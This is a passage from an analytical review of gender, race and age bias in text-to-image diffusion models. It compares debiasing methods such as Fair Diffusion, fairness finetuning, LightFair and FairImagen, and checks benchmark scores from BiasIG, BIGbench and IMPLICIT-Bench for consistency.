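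With the same weights, the base model's scores for sex, race and age combine to 88.64, exactly two points above its published headline score of 86.64. The headline score, which is the most important number, may therefore be wrong. The seven other unmodified models all have headline scores between their lowest and highest component scores, but the base model does not. A misprint would explain this, but the repeat runs all gave scores close to 86.64.

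The choice between the two figures makes a large difference to Fair Diffusion:

| | Distance covered from 86.64 | Distance covered from 88.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Diffusion | 19% | 5% |
| Fairness finetuning | 42% | 32% |
| PreciseDebias | 51% | 42% |

A second reason to doubt Fair Diffusion's published gain is that its headline score rose by 2.54 points, although no single attribute score rose by more than 1.55. A weighted average of the attribute scores can't rise by more than the largest rise among them, so the headline and attribute scores can't both be right.

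PreciseDebias's lead over fairness finetuning is also uncertain. It did better on race but worse on sex and age. With the published attribute scores, it would lead overall only if race counted for more than half the total. If sex and race counted twice as much as age, fairness finetuning would lead by 93.2 to 92.3. In BiasIG, Luo and colleagues treat PreciseDebias's win as a sign that rewriting prompts with language models has potential. The attribute scores support that for race, but they don't establish that PreciseDebias is the better method overall.

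### The fall in the manifestation factor

All three methods also lowered the manifestation factor, which Luo and colleagues interpret as a weaker tendency toward discrimination. Ignorance and discrimination balance at 50, and the base model is 14.03 points above that. Fair Diffusion reduces this distance by 41 per cent, PreciseDebias by 46 per cent and fairness finetuning by 58 per cent. All three remain on the discrimination side, which is consistent with the statement in BiasIG's abstract that debiasing methods show "a persistent tendency toward discrimination". Repeat runs of the base model varied by only 0.2 points, so chance doesn't explain the reductions.

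The factor also falls when every deviation from the target shrinks equally, so its fall doesn't mean that the methods specifically weakened the association between good words and favoured groups. A uniform reduction of 23 per cent would produce Fair Diffusion's result, 26 per cent would produce PreciseDebias's, and 35 per cent would produce fairness finetuning's.

In the early version of BIGbench, Luo and colleagues tested Safe Latent Diffusion in place of fairness finetuning, but they later dropped it from the comparison. The method, designed to keep inappropriate content out of generated pictures, also changes the denoising process. It raised the implicit score only from 86.64 to 87.3, about 5 per cent of the distance to 100, while the manifestation factor fell to 58.16, slightly lower than with Fair Diffusion. This is further reason for caution, because a model's factor can improve considerably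 while the people in its pictures remain almost as far from the target as before.

### The missing explicit scores

BIGbench reports an explicit bias score for all eight unmodified models but for none of the three debiasing methods. Luo and colleagues write that the methods are "exclusively optimized for implicit generative bias", so they compared them only on the implicit score and the manifestation factor. The comparison therefore left out about nine tenths of the benchmark's prompts.

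A debiasing method could raise or lower explicit bias even if it isn't designed to correct it. The base model scored 87.91 on explicit prompts, so about one picture in eight failed to show the requested attribute. Fair Diffusion might steer against a request for "a male firefighter", and PreciseDebias might add an ethnicity to a prompt that already names one. Fairness finetuning changes the text encoder, which also processes words like "male" and "Black" in users' prompts. BiasIG already contained the prompts needed to measure these effects, and Luo and colleagues ran them on the base model in less than six hours on eight graphics cards, including the labelling.

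## Later methods, and how they score the earlier ones

BiasIG's comparison of the three methods scores occupations against the US workforce, and its tables contradict one another. Two later papers tested Fair Diffusion and fairness finetuning, but not PreciseDebias, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their results are easier to interpret because the target was equal shares. But each paper also introduces a competing method, so readers need to know how that method works and how its developers set up the test.

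### Training on a wider range of people

The most direct correction is to finetune the model on more varied pictures. Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues at Runway, a company that develops image and video generators, did this in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (October 2023). They generated pictures from prompts that combined different ethnicities, genders, professions and age groups, then finetuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on them. This method, which they call diversity finetuning, gets its balance from the training pictures rather than from a loss computed on each batch, as fairness finetuning does. A balanced mix of skin tones in the training pictures gave better results than the other mixes they tried.

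Runway reports that diversity finetuning improved disparate impact, a group fairness metric, by 150 per cent for perceived skin tone and 97.7 per cent for perceived gender. Disparate impact is usually the rate for one group divided by the rate for a reference group, so a ratio of 1 means parity. The reference groups here are people with light skin and men. If the percentages are increases in that ratio, the ratio for skin tone became two and a half times as large, and the ratio for gender almost doubled.

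Such percentages don't show how close the model came to parity, and even a gain of 150 per cent can leave a large skew. Suppose the model first drew 20 women and 80 men, a ratio of 0.25. An increase of 97.7 per cent raises the ratio to 0.49, or 33 women in 100 pictures, and the pairwise frequency gap falls from .60 to .34. If the model had started with only 5 women in 100, the same percentage increase would have raised that number to about 9 and reduced the gap from .90 to .81.

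### Small pushes towards people the model can already draw

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that training is unnecessary because Stable Diffusion can already draw the people it underrepresents. Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed women in only 3 per cent of its pictures of CEOs. They asked whether the starting noise that leads to those pictures of women is scattered at random or forms regions that a small adjustment could reach.

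To test whether the starting noise that leads to women is scattered at random, they generated pictures of "a female CEO", added noise to turn them back into something like starting noise, and denoised them again with the neutral prompt "A photo of a CEO". If it were, this should give no more women than usual. It gave more, and the share of the less common sex also rose for doctors, nurses and teachers. The test shows that a weak hint can change the sex of the person pictured, but it is weaker evidence about how ordinary starting noise is arranged, because the noised pictures may have kept a faint trace of the originals.

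They also generated 1,000 pictures per occupation at each of five guidance scales. The share of the more common sex rose with the scale, so guidance does widen the skew in pictures of people. Lowering the scale reduced the skew but made the pictures match their prompts less closely. Adding random noise to the text vectors had the same drawback.

Their own method, weak guidance, gives the push a direction. For each picture, the program randomly picks a group $k$, such as "female". It subtracts the text encoder's vectors for an empty prompt from its vectors for the group's name, which gives a direction $\mathbf a_k$, and adds this to some of the prompt's vectors:

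$$\hat{\mathbf c}=\mathbf c+\mathbf m\odot\mathbf a_k$$

The mask $\mathbf m$ is 0 for the words of the prompt and 1 from the end-of-text marker onwards, so the push changes the marker and the padding after it but not the vectors for "CEO". The encoder returns a fixed number of vectors, so a short prompt leaves many positions of padding. The U-Net receives the changed vectors in the first denoising steps, then alternates between the changed and the original ones. Like Fair Diffusion, the method combines a random draw with the model's own representation of each group, but it needs no extra U-Net runs.

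For the main test, Kim and colleagues chose eight occupations in which the base model exaggerated the skew of its training data by roughly ten percentage points or more. Men dominated the pictures of CEOs, doctors, pilots and technicians, and women those of fashion designers, librarians, teachers and nurses. They generated 1,000 pictures per occupation and used CLIP to label the sex of the people shown. They measured bias as the average distance from a 50 per cent share, which is half the pairwise frequency gap. Weak guidance reduced that gap from .81 to .33. Results ranged from near parity for teachers (49 per cent men) to almost no effect for nurses (4 per cent men).

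The method worked much less well with other prompts. The 2025 supplement to *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* lists results for 35 occupations in five other wordings, such as "a lawyer in the workplace". Averaging each occupation's share of women over the five wordings gives an average gap of .65 for the base model and .63 with weak guidance. The appendix of the earlier preprint reports a better result for weak guidance on the same test, equivalent to .43. The two versions describe different settings, which may explain the difference.

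### New text vectors: LightFair and FairImagen

Weak guidance adds a random shift to the text vectors. LightFair (Han et al., NeurIPS 2025) finetunes the text encoder so that neutral prompts are no longer biased towards one group. CLIP places the text "CEO" closer to pictures of male CEOs than female ones, and "nurse" closer to pictures of female nurses than male ones. Across 80 occupations, a larger difference between the two distances correlated with a stronger skew in the generated pictures.

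LightFair therefore tries to make the distances equal. For an occupation such as "doctor", it generates pictures of each group ("male doctor", "female doctor") and averages their CLIP image vectors into one centre per group. The main loss is the standard deviation of the distances to these centres:

$$\ell_o=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(s_i-\bar s\right)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the cosine distance between the neutral prompt's text vector and the centre of group $i$, and $\bar s$ is the average of these distances. A second loss keeps prompt and picture equally well matched for all groups. A third stops the neutral prompt's vector from drifting too far from the pictures.

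Han and colleagues also prove that equal distances are equivalent to equal shares, but the proof assumes that the protected attribute and the occupation are statistically independent. LightFair is meant to correct the association between the two, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

During generation, the original encoder guides the first quarter of the denoising steps and the finetuned one guides the rest, when features that show a person's sex appear. Switching encoders too late has little effect because those features have already formed. Kim and colleagues' experiments with SDXL fit this account. When the prompt named the less common sex for roughly the first half of the steps and then returned to neutral wording, about 90 per cent of the pictures for most occupations showed that sex. A person's sex seems to be largely settled by the midpoint, which strengthens the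 suspicion that Fair Diffusion's long warm-up may have lowered its score on BiasIG.

LightFair's main test covers six occupations: doctor, CEO, taxi driver, nurse, artist and teacher. Han and colleagues generated 100 pictures of each, using prompts of the form "Photo portrait of a CEO, a person", and repeated the evaluation five times. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gender gap fell from .73 to .30 and the gap between three racial groups from .54 to .18. On version 2.1, the gender gap fell from .85 to .33 and the racial gap from .63 to .40.

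LightFair's gain, like that of fairness finetuning, was smaller on natural prompts. On 30 captions from web pictures, the gender gap fell only from .61 to .48. LightFair was probably trained on the six occupations in its main test, because the training procedure takes a particular occupation as input and the paper describes no separate set of training occupations.

FairImagen also edits the text vectors, but it changes no weights in the image model. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, start with a small set of prompts that name a group, such as "a lady playing computer". They then look for a set of directions that preserves most of the differences between prompts but not the differences between groups:

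$$\min_{P^\top P=I}\;-\operatorname{Tr}\left(P^\top\Sigma P\right)+\lambda\lVert BP\rVert^2$$

The columns of $P$ are the directions to keep. The first term rewards directions along which the prompts vary a lot, as measured by their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The second penalises directions along which the groups differ, as measured by $B$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. FairImagen projects each new prompt onto the kept directions, which removes much of the information about the group. Projection alone can produce overly neutral people, such as men who look feminine, so FairImagen also shifts the prompt randomly along a group's direction.

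Fu and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3, generating 12 pictures for each of 100 occupations. The face-analysis software DeepFace labelled the people by sex and by five racial groups. The study's fairness score for the two sexes is one minus the pairwise gap. For race, the score can be converted into the share of faces that would have to change to make the groups equal in size.

| | Gender gap | Faces that would have to change for racial equality |
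|---|---|---|
| Base model | .83 | 65% |
| FairImagen, one attribute at a time | .44 | 49% |
| FairImagen, both together | .46 | 54% |
| Group named in the prompt, one attribute at a time | .27 | 44% |
| Group named in the prompt, both together | .31 | 42% |

When FairImagen corrected gender and race together, it kept about 95 per cent of its gain for gender but only 65 per cent of its gain for race. The two scores also sometimes diverged when Fu and colleagues changed the number of directions to keep. By contrast, weak guidance in Kim and colleagues' supplement reduced bias in both attributes slightly more when it corrected them together than separately, though they used a different image model and classifier.

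With only 12 pictures per occupation, a fair random process would still have an average gender gap of about .23, so part of FairImagen's remaining .44 is due to chance. Prompts that name a group did better than FairImagen on both attributes, with better picture quality and almost the same match to the prompt. Fu and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound because a person must write the prompts, but PreciseDebias and VersusDebias automate that work. Their paper cites Fair Diffusion as a model for these handwritten prompts, but the prompts don't steer the noise prediction as Fair Diffusion does, so the result doesn't test Fair Diffusion.

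### Correcting the encoder and the U-Net together

In *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026), Mansi, Kori and Leofante object to training only the encoder or only the U-Net. They argue that the U-Net learned to respond to the original encoder's vectors, so if training changes only the encoder, the U-Net may receive vectors it can't interpret, and some pictures then show nothing recognisable. If training changes only the U-Net, the encoder keeps associating "nurse" with women.

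Their method, CO-ALIGN, represents the associations in each part of the model as a concept graph. The nodes are concepts such as "nurse", "male nurse" and "female nurse", and the edges show how closely the model connects them. For the text encoder, edge strength is the cosine similarity between two concepts' vectors. The U-Net has no single vector for a concept, so CO-ALIGN finds the cross-attention weights that most affect how well a picture matches the concept. Two concepts have a strong edge if they depend on similar weights.

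Finetuning then moves the embedding of "nurse" until it is equally close to those of "male nurse" and "female nurse", while another loss keeps those two embeddings fixed. The program corrects the encoder first and then adapts the U-Net to it. It also repeats some of the ordinary noise-prediction training to keep the model from losing unrelated concepts.

Mansi and colleagues tested CO-ALIGN on Stable Diffusion with four occupations. They compared it with fairness finetuning and other methods that change only the encoder or only the U-Net. Those methods reduced the imbalance between groups but sharply increased the share of incoherent pictures. CO-ALIGN improved fairness by 30 per cent over the previous best result and reduced incoherent pictures by 88 per cent. Both figures are relative, and four occupations are a narrow basis for a general claim about fairness finetuning.

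Other measurements show a milder loss of quality. In Han and colleagues' test, pictures from the fairness-finetuned model matched their prompts as well as the base model's did (29.34 and 29.31), though an automatic score for aesthetic quality fell from 4.78 to 4.38. Kim and colleagues tested fairness finetuning and Fair Diffusion on 30,000 captions of everyday scenes, most of them nothing like the training prompts. Fairness finetuning lowered the score for matching the prompt from 26.42 to 25.61 and raised a measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, from .53 to .78. Fair Diffusion changed the two scores less, to 26.03 and .59. These averages can hide a minority of failed pictures, so they don't refute Mansi and colleagues' finding.

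Han and colleagues also found some support for correcting both the text encoder and the U-Net. When they combined LightFair's text encoder with a fairness-finetuned U-Net, the gender gap fell to .23, compared with .38 for fairness finetuning alone and .30 for LightFair alone.

### Two retests that disagree

The table shows the pairwise frequency gaps from the two papers that report scores for Fair Diffusion and fairness finetuning. The first four rows come from Kim and colleagues and the last two from Han and colleagues. The target in every row is equal shares. The last column shows the gap for weak guidance or LightFair.

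| Attribute and prompts | Stable Diffusion version | Labelled by | Base model | Fair Diffusion | Fairness finetuning | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 8 occupations, "A photo of a CEO" | 1.5 | CLIP | .81 | .33 | .53 | .33 |
| Gender, same 8 occupations | 1.5 | 40 people | .68 | .31 | not tested | .31 |
| Gender, 35 occupations in five other wordings | 1.5 | CLIP | .65 | .27 | .48 | .63 |
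| Gender, same 8 occupations | 2 | CLIP | .89 | .35 | not tested | .72 |
| Gender, 6 occupations, "Photo portrait of a CEO, a person" | 1.5 | face classifier | .73 | .79 | .38 | .30 |
| Race (3 groups), same 6 occupations | 1.5 | face classifier | .54 | .50 | .20 | .18 |

Scores within a row are directly comparable. The first two rows differ mainly in who labelled the pictures, while the first and fourth differ mainly in the version of Stable Diffusion. The first and fifth share a version, a metric and a target, but use different occupations, prompt wording and classifiers, so only a large difference between their scores is meaningful. The racial row has a maximum of .67 and can't be compared with the gender rows, or directly with Shen and colleagues' gaps for four racial groups.

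Both papers find that fairness finetuning works, but less well than in Shen and colleagues' own test, where it cut the gender gap by two thirds to three quarters. It cut the gap by 48 per cent in Han and colleagues' test, and by 34 and 26 per cent in Kim and colleagues' two tests. Prompt wording probably explains part of the difference. Han and colleagues' prompts, which gave the largest reduction of the three, end in "a person", as the training prompts did. Kim and colleagues used the weights that Shen and colleagues released, so their weaker results can't be due to errors in repeating the training.

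The scores for Fair Diffusion are harder to reconcile. Kim and colleagues found that it removed more than half of the gender gap in every test. Han and colleagues found no reduction, but a small rise from .73 to .79 that could be due to chance. They suggest that overcorrection may have replaced one bias with another. If each sex is drawn equally often, such overcorrection could happen only if steering worked much better towards one sex than the other.

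Kim and colleagues' results show such an imbalance. Fair Diffusion reduced the average distance from equal shares by about 80 per cent in the four occupations that the base model depicted mostly as men, but by only a third in the four that it depicted mostly as women. The share of women among pilots rose from 15 to 74 per cent. If the program steered half the pilots towards women and half towards men, CLIP must have labelled as women at least 48 per cent of those steered towards men. Kim and colleagues report that people in Fair Diffusion's pictures often combined male and female features, which may have led CLIP to mislabel them.

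This imbalance doesn't fully explain Han and colleagues' result, since their six occupations include CEO and doctor, where Fair Diffusion came close to equal shares in the other test. The steering did change the pictures, which scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the base model's, the same as for fairness finetuning. Han and colleagues list no settings for Fair Diffusion, so readers can't check whether its warm-up, strength or descriptions caused the poor result. Kim and colleagues used 50 steps, a scale of 3 and a threshold of 0.9, which differ somewhat from the settings in Friedrich and colleagues' sample code. Kim and colleagues' result also agrees with the original one, so Han and colleagues' score is better evidence that Fair Diffusion can fail under some settings than that it generally fails.

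### What human raters confirmed

Kim and colleagues asked 40 people to look at ten pictures per occupation and count those that showed the less common sex. By these counts, the gap was .68 for the base model and .31 for Fair Diffusion, compared with .81 and .33 by CLIP. This is the only human count in either paper, and it confirms that Fair Diffusion greatly reduced gender bias on those eight occupations. If Kim and colleagues scored each set of ten separately, even a perfectly balanced model would have had a gap of about .25 by chance, so the true remaining bias could be small.

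No such count exists for fairness finetuning. Han and colleagues asked 30 people to rate fairness on a five-point scale, and the average was 1.9 for the base model, 3.2 for fairness finetuning and 4.3 for LightFair. The raters agreed only slightly, with a kappa of .16, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They also rated two other methods higher than fairness finetuning, even though those methods had larger measured gender gaps. Impressions of fairness may depend on picture quality or variety as well as on the balance of groups. The ratings therefore support the claim that fairness finetuning reduces bias, but they do not show by how much.

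### How far to trust rivals

Developers of a new method choose the occupations, wording and classifier for its tests, and they have more reason to tune their own method's settings than those of older methods. LightFair ranks first on both bias measures in its main test, but it had probably seen the test occupations in training. Weak guidance ties with Fair Diffusion in its main test, but only because that test uses eight occupations, one wording and one version.

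In Kim and colleagues' supplementary tables, Fair Diffusion does better than their own method, weak guidance. Across 35 occupations in other wordings, Fair Diffusion left a gap of .27 and weak guidance left .63. On Stable Diffusion 2, the gaps were .35 and .72, though the preprint lists a higher share of male fashion designers for Fair Diffusion there, which would lower its gap from .35 to .27. These results deserve extra weight because developers' comparisons usually favour their own method.

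Fairness finetuning also very likely reduces bias under classifiers other than the one used in its own paper, because both rival teams measured a clear reduction despite having an interest in making it look weak. The size of the reduction is less certain. The rivals' figures understate what the method can do if their prompts or settings put it at a disadvantage, but people who write their own short prompts face the same disadvantage.

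The two retests also give opposite rankings. Fair Diffusion did better than fairness finetuning in Kim and colleagues' tests, but worse in Han and colleagues' test and on BiasIG. The case for fairness finetuning is stronger for race. Han and colleagues found that it reduced racial bias by 63 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for Fair Diffusion, and Kim and colleagues didn't report racial scores for either method.

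### Newer image models

Later papers retested Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2, and fairness finetuning only on 1.5. Kim and colleagues left the older methods out of their SDXL comparison because SDXL has a different architecture. Friedrich and colleagues had tested Fair Diffusion on three other models themselves, but none of these papers gives a score for Fair Diffusion or fairness finetuning on SDXL or Stable Diffusion 3.

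Some of the newer corrections work on newer models. Runway's percentages include results for SDXL, which still has a U-Net. Weak guidance reduced the gender gap from .73 to .48 on SDXL and from .96 to .70 on Stable Diffusion 3, which replaces the U-Net with a transformer. The gains on Stable Diffusion 3 were very uneven. The share of the less common sex rose from zero to 26 per cent among CEOs, but only to 0.1 per cent among nurses.

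FairImagen nearly halved the gender gap on Stable Diffusion 3, over a much larger set of occupations. Han and colleagues also tried LightFair on a transformer-based version of Stable Diffusion, where the gap fell only from .33 to .29. They call that evaluation preliminary, and the change is smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs in their main test. Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, is the newest image model named in these five papers.

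## Effects on named attributes, untargeted attributes and group scenes

Most of the scores so far come from prompts that don't specify sex, race or age. Prompts that name them matter too, because many methods correct implicit bias by naming a group. When a program adds "South Asian" to "a tennis player", the image model has to draw a South Asian person without changing anything else, including the balance of men and women. PreciseDebias relies on this directly, and Fair Diffusion relies on it too because its descriptions pass through the same text encoder. Fairness finetuning adds no words, but its main version changes that encoder, so it could change the images a user gets for "a Black nurse".

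Researchers have measured some side effects on a debiased Stable Diffusion, including damaged pictures and failures with prompts that mention clothing. The results on tennis players, couples and requests that contradict a stereotype come from unmodified models, so applying them to debiased models is an inference.

### Requests that unmodified models miss

The base model's explicit score of 87.9 hides large differences between kinds of prompt. Luo and colleagues break it down in BIGbench, along with the scores of seven newer models, three of which appear here:

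| | Adjectives | Occupations | Social relations | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 91.0 | 92.6 | 64.6 | 87.9 |
| SDXL | 92.8 | 96.4 | 75.3 | 92.5 |
| SDXL Turbo | 88.9 | 92.0 | 76.1 | 89.0 |
| PixArt-Σ | 97.9 | 98.1 | 83.3 | 95.7 |

All eight models did best when the prompt named a sex and worst when it named an age. Labelling errors explain part of the difference. The labeller misjudged age in about one in twenty test pictures, so even a model that always drew the right age would lose about five points.

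In the earlier FAIntbench, Luo and colleagues also found that all seven models did best on sex, but two did worst on race instead of age. They labelled the pictures with CLIP, which is poor at identifying age, so the BIGbench result is more reliable. The change of labeller may also explain why PixArt-Σ had the worst explicit score in FAIntbench and the best in BIGbench.

In BIGbench, PixArt-Σ also had the lowest implicit score of the eight models, 82.4. It draws the group specified in a prompt, but its output is heavily skewed when the prompt doesn't specify one. Rewriting the prompt should therefore work well on this model, which is consistent with the large gain VersusDebias achieved on it.

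The base model's success rate in following requests was 92.6 per cent for occupations in BIGbench, lower than the 97.6 per cent that Clemmer and colleagues reported for the ethnicities PreciseDebias added. However, BIGbench's figure includes requests for an age, and its prompts are longer. Its success rate also varies by field, from 81.8 per cent for protective services, such as firefighters and soldiers, to 95.9 per cent for political and legal jobs. A prompt rewriter that works well for lawyers could therefore miss its target for soldiers.

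### A race word that changes the sex ratio

Even when the model draws the requested group, the added word can affect an attribute the prompt leaves open. In BiasIG, Luo and colleagues illustrate this with SDXL Turbo and the prompt "tennis player". The last column is a calculation from their figures that assumes a rewriter picks each of the four races equally often and the model always draws the race named.

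| Race named in the prompt | Women in the pictures | Share of all the women drawn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | |
| White | 56.3% | 37% |
| Black | 40.0% | 26% |
| East Asian | 35.3% | 23% |
| South Asian | 21.9% | 14% |

With equal draws, the overall share of women is the average of the four figures:

$$\frac{56.3+40.0+35.3+21.9}{4}=38.4\%$$

The rewriter would thus balance the races but turn an even split between the sexes into about three men for every two women, raising the gender gap from .02 to .23. Race and sex would also be linked, since more than a third of the women would be white and one in seven would be South Asian.

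Against a target of half women, this would lower BiasIG's implicit score for sex only from 100 to 98.7. A large gain on race could easily outweigh that drop and raise the overall score.

The East Asian players included almost two men for each woman, although Luo and colleagues describe the sex ratio as balanced for every race except South Asian. Most of the percentages correspond to whole-number counts out of 320 pictures. If the sample was 320 pictures, chance could easily explain the small rise for white players, but not the falls for the other three groups.

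The example covers one prompt and one model, SDXL Turbo, which generates pictures in far fewer steps than the base model. Gandikota and colleagues found a similar effect in Stable Diffusion, where prompts describing a person as Native American produced almost only men. Luo and colleagues warn that methods like PreciseDebias could therefore reduce racial bias while increasing gender bias. A prompt rewriter can avoid most of this by randomly choosing a sex as well as a race, as in "a female South Asian tennis player", because models follow requests for a sex better than requests for any other attribute.

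The benchmark's results for PreciseDebias itself don't show the predicted harm. Its score for sex rose for adjectives. The score fell for occupations, but the method's target of equal numbers in every job can explain that.

In the clearest measurement on a debiased Stable Diffusion, the share of old people fell when Shen and colleagues finetuned the base model for gender and race. BIGbench's breakdown is partly consistent with this. Under fairness finetuning, the implicit score for age fell from 85.7 to 83.1 for adjectives and from 77.6 to 72.3 for social relations, but rose from 78.0 to 79.0 for occupations. Another table in the same appendix shows the age score for all prompts rising to 82.9, so the benchmark is inconclusive.

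### Two people in one picture

Prompts about social relations are hard for every model in BIGbench. They describe two people, such as a manager and an intern, and say who stands on the left and who on the right. The base model scored 76.8 for hierarchical relations, 80.1 for instructional ones, such as teacher and student, and 55.2 for intimate ones, such as husband and wife. If a picture counts as correct only when both people match the prompt, that requirement explains part of the drop. A model that drew each person correctly 80 per cent of the time would get both right in 64 per cent of pictures, which is about the base model's overall score for these scenes.

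All eight models failed to draw "one East Asian husband with one White wife", but they mostly succeeded when the husband was White and the wife East Asian. The models can evidently draw people of both races, but they have trouble applying "East Asian" to the husband and "White" to the wife. Luo and colleagues attribute the pattern to a stereotype about East Asian men and suspect that training data contain too few pictures of mixed groups. They show sample pictures but give no success rate for either couple.

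Counting people by race and gender could miss this error. If a model swapped the spouses' races, the picture would still contain one East Asian and one white person, and one man and one woman. With a rewriter that drew each spouse's race at random, such swaps would leave the right mix of people but too few East Asian husbands with white wives. This is an inference from unmodified models, because Luo and colleagues ran no explicit prompts on the three debiasing methods. Shen and colleagues' tests with two and three people used prompts that named no attributes, so they don't cover such pairs either.

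### Requests that contradict a stereotype

The results for couples suggest that a request fails more often when it contradicts what the model would draw anyway. Dai and colleagues tested this systematically with IMPLICIT-Bench, published in September 2026. They took human-written stereotypes from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two datasets compiled to test language models. A language model turned each stereotype into three prompts, such as the neutral "A person sprinting on a track field" and two versions that ask for a Black or a white person.

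They generated pictures for 4,705 such scenes with Qwen-Image and kept 1,831 in which at least one of two automatic judges found that the neutral pictures leaned towards the stereotype. Twelve volunteers then checked a sample of 100 and agreed in 76 per cent of their answers that the association was a real stereotype.

In the selected scenes, 52 per cent of the neutral pictures showed the stereotype and 5 per cent showed its opposite. Overall, Qwen-Image followed 72 per cent of requests for the stereotype and 48 per cent of requests for the opposite. The difference grew with the strength of the default:

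| Neutral pictures that showed the stereotype | Requests for the stereotype followed | Requests for the opposite followed |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | about 38% | about 38% |
| One or two of three | 81% | about 53% |
| All three | 97% | 54% |

In the last group, when a picture should have shown the opposite of the stereotype, it showed the stereotype 31 per cent of the time. The figure was under 3 per cent in scenes without a default. Qwen-Image drew a man in every picture that Dai and colleagues sampled for the prompt "a woman mover helping with relocation".

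These rates would make a prompt rewriter much less effective. If it requested the stereotype and its opposite equally often in scenes with the strongest default, about 64 per cent of the pictures would show the stereotype (the average of 97 and 31) and only about 27 per cent the opposite. PreciseDebias's high success rates don't contradict this, because Clemmer and colleagues tested ordinary occupations, while Dai and colleagues chose scenes with a known bias. Many of the stereotypes Dai and colleagues tested also concern something other than sex, race or age, such as whether an army commander looks intimidating or kind.

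Stable Diffusion 3 shows the same pattern as Qwen-Image. The difference between the two success rates rose from zero in scenes without a default to 59 percentage points in scenes with the strongest defaults, where 48 per cent of the pictures meant to show the opposite of the stereotype showed the stereotype instead. Dai and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. If a model can barely draw an attribute in a given scene, that attribute would be rare in neutral pictures and hard to get on request, even if the default did not block the request.

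They also tried to weaken the defaults, again on Qwen-Image. One method had a language model rewrite the neutral prompt, and another shifted the prompt's text vectors away from the stereotype. They scored each picture from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype and checked whether it still matched the neutral prompt. Their combined score is

$$S=100\cdot\operatorname{mean}\left[Y\left(1-\frac{b}{5}\right)\right]$$

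where $b$ is the stereotype rating and $Y$ is 1 if the picture matches the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. A method therefore gains nothing by drawing a different scene.

The unmodified model scored 27.4. Rewriting raised this to 36.0 when the rewriter was given the stereotype the scene evoked, and to 30.3 when it retrieved the most similar one from a database. Without this information, rewriting lowered the score to 26.6. Every version of the rewriting produced more pictures that didn't match the prompt. With the right stereotype supplied, the share of matching pictures fell from 87.5 to 80.4 per cent. A different automatic judge also rated the pictures as less stereotyped after rewriting, but its ratings showed no significant gain in the combined score.

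Like Fair Diffusion's lookup table, rewriting thus worked well only when someone had already identified the bias. A general instruction can also increase bias. In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) found that debiasing prompts made videos of janitors and postal workers more strongly associated with Black people, and those of nurses and elementary school teachers more strongly associated with women.

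### Overlap between occupation and gender inside the model

A debiasing method can make the shares of men and women nearly equal without changing how the model represents an occupation. Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2025), in *BIASMAP*, looked for this in Stable Diffusion 1.5, both unmodified and debiased. They generated 100 faces for each of 20 occupations and used the U-Net's cross-attention to map which parts of each picture responded to the occupation word and which to "gender". Their technique can compute a map for any word, so "gender" did not have to be in the prompt.

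For each of the two words, they kept the pixels with the strongest response, then divided the area the two regions shared by the total area they covered. The result is 0 if the regions are separate and 1 if they coincide. They did the same for "race". The gender gap in the table is the pairwise frequency gap, with CLIP as the labeller.

| | Gender gap | Overlap with "gender" | Overlap with "race" |
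|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | .59 | .363 | .414 |
| Fair Diffusion | .14 | .393 | .438 |
| ITI-GEN | .17 | .358 | .403 |
| H-Space | .09 | .312 | .388 |
| UCE | .25 | .352 | .411 |
| BiasMap | .48 | .215 | .250 |
| Fair Diffusion with BiasMap | .16 | .189 | .240 |

ITI-GEN learns new prompt tokens from photographs, and H-Space edits features inside the U-Net. Fair Diffusion removed about three quarters of the gender gap, but the overlap rose slightly. ITI-GEN and UCE left the overlap almost unchanged. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that equal shares in the output don't guarantee fairness inside the model.

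The overlap rises only slightly under Fair Diffusion, from .363 to .393. If each region covers 30 per cent of the picture (the cut-off used in their own correction), the shared part grew from about 53 to 56 per cent of each region. Two regions of that size placed at random would have an overlap of .18.

It is also debatable whether overlap is a form of bias. The prompts asked for "the face of" a worker, and a viewer would look at the face for signs of both sex and occupation. A model could draw women and men equally often, without stereotyped features, and still use the same pixels to show sex and occupation. The measure is better evidence that the two concepts remain connected inside the model than that viewers would notice unfairness in the pictures.

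BiasMap, the correction proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues, calculates the overlap at each denoising step and adjusts the noise prediction to reduce it. In an example with an architect, the response to the occupation moved away from the face towards objects and clothing typical of the job. Used alone, BiasMap reduced the overlap but left a gender gap of .48, so Chakraborty and colleagues recommend combining it with a method that balances the groups.

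Chakraborty and colleagues also report one of the few results on race for Fair Diffusion. Their measure of racial imbalance fell from .82 to .32, a 61 per cent reduction, whereas Han and colleagues measured only 7 per cent. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe Fair Diffusion as alternating groups in the prompt, while the original program steers the noise prediction. As with BiasIG, it is unclear whether they ran the original program.

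### The picture quality cost of learned prompts

ITI-GEN avoids words such as "fair skin tone", which a model can misinterpret, by learning three extra tokens for each group from reference photographs. It adjusts the tokens until the difference between two groups' prompts points in the same direction in CLIP's embedding space as the difference between their photographs. At generation time, it picks a group at random and adds that group's tokens to the prompt.

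*Fair Queue* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) found that learned tokens damage some of the pictures. With tokens for "smiling" and "high cheekbones", Stable Diffusion sometimes drew dogs, several distorted faces or vague cartoons instead of a person. Photographs of smiling and unsmiling people also differ in pose and accessories, and the tokens apparently encoded some of these unrelated differences. For these two attributes, prompts in ordinary words gave better pictures and a more equal split between people with and without the attribute.

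The researchers switched prompts partway through denoising to find out when the damage occurs. Images were still damaged when denoising started with the learned tokens and finished with ordinary words, but they came out well when the order was reversed. The learned tokens therefore cause the damage in the early steps, which determine the layout. In those steps, attention to the learned tokens was scattered over unrelated areas, and even "of" and "a" produced unusually strong responses.

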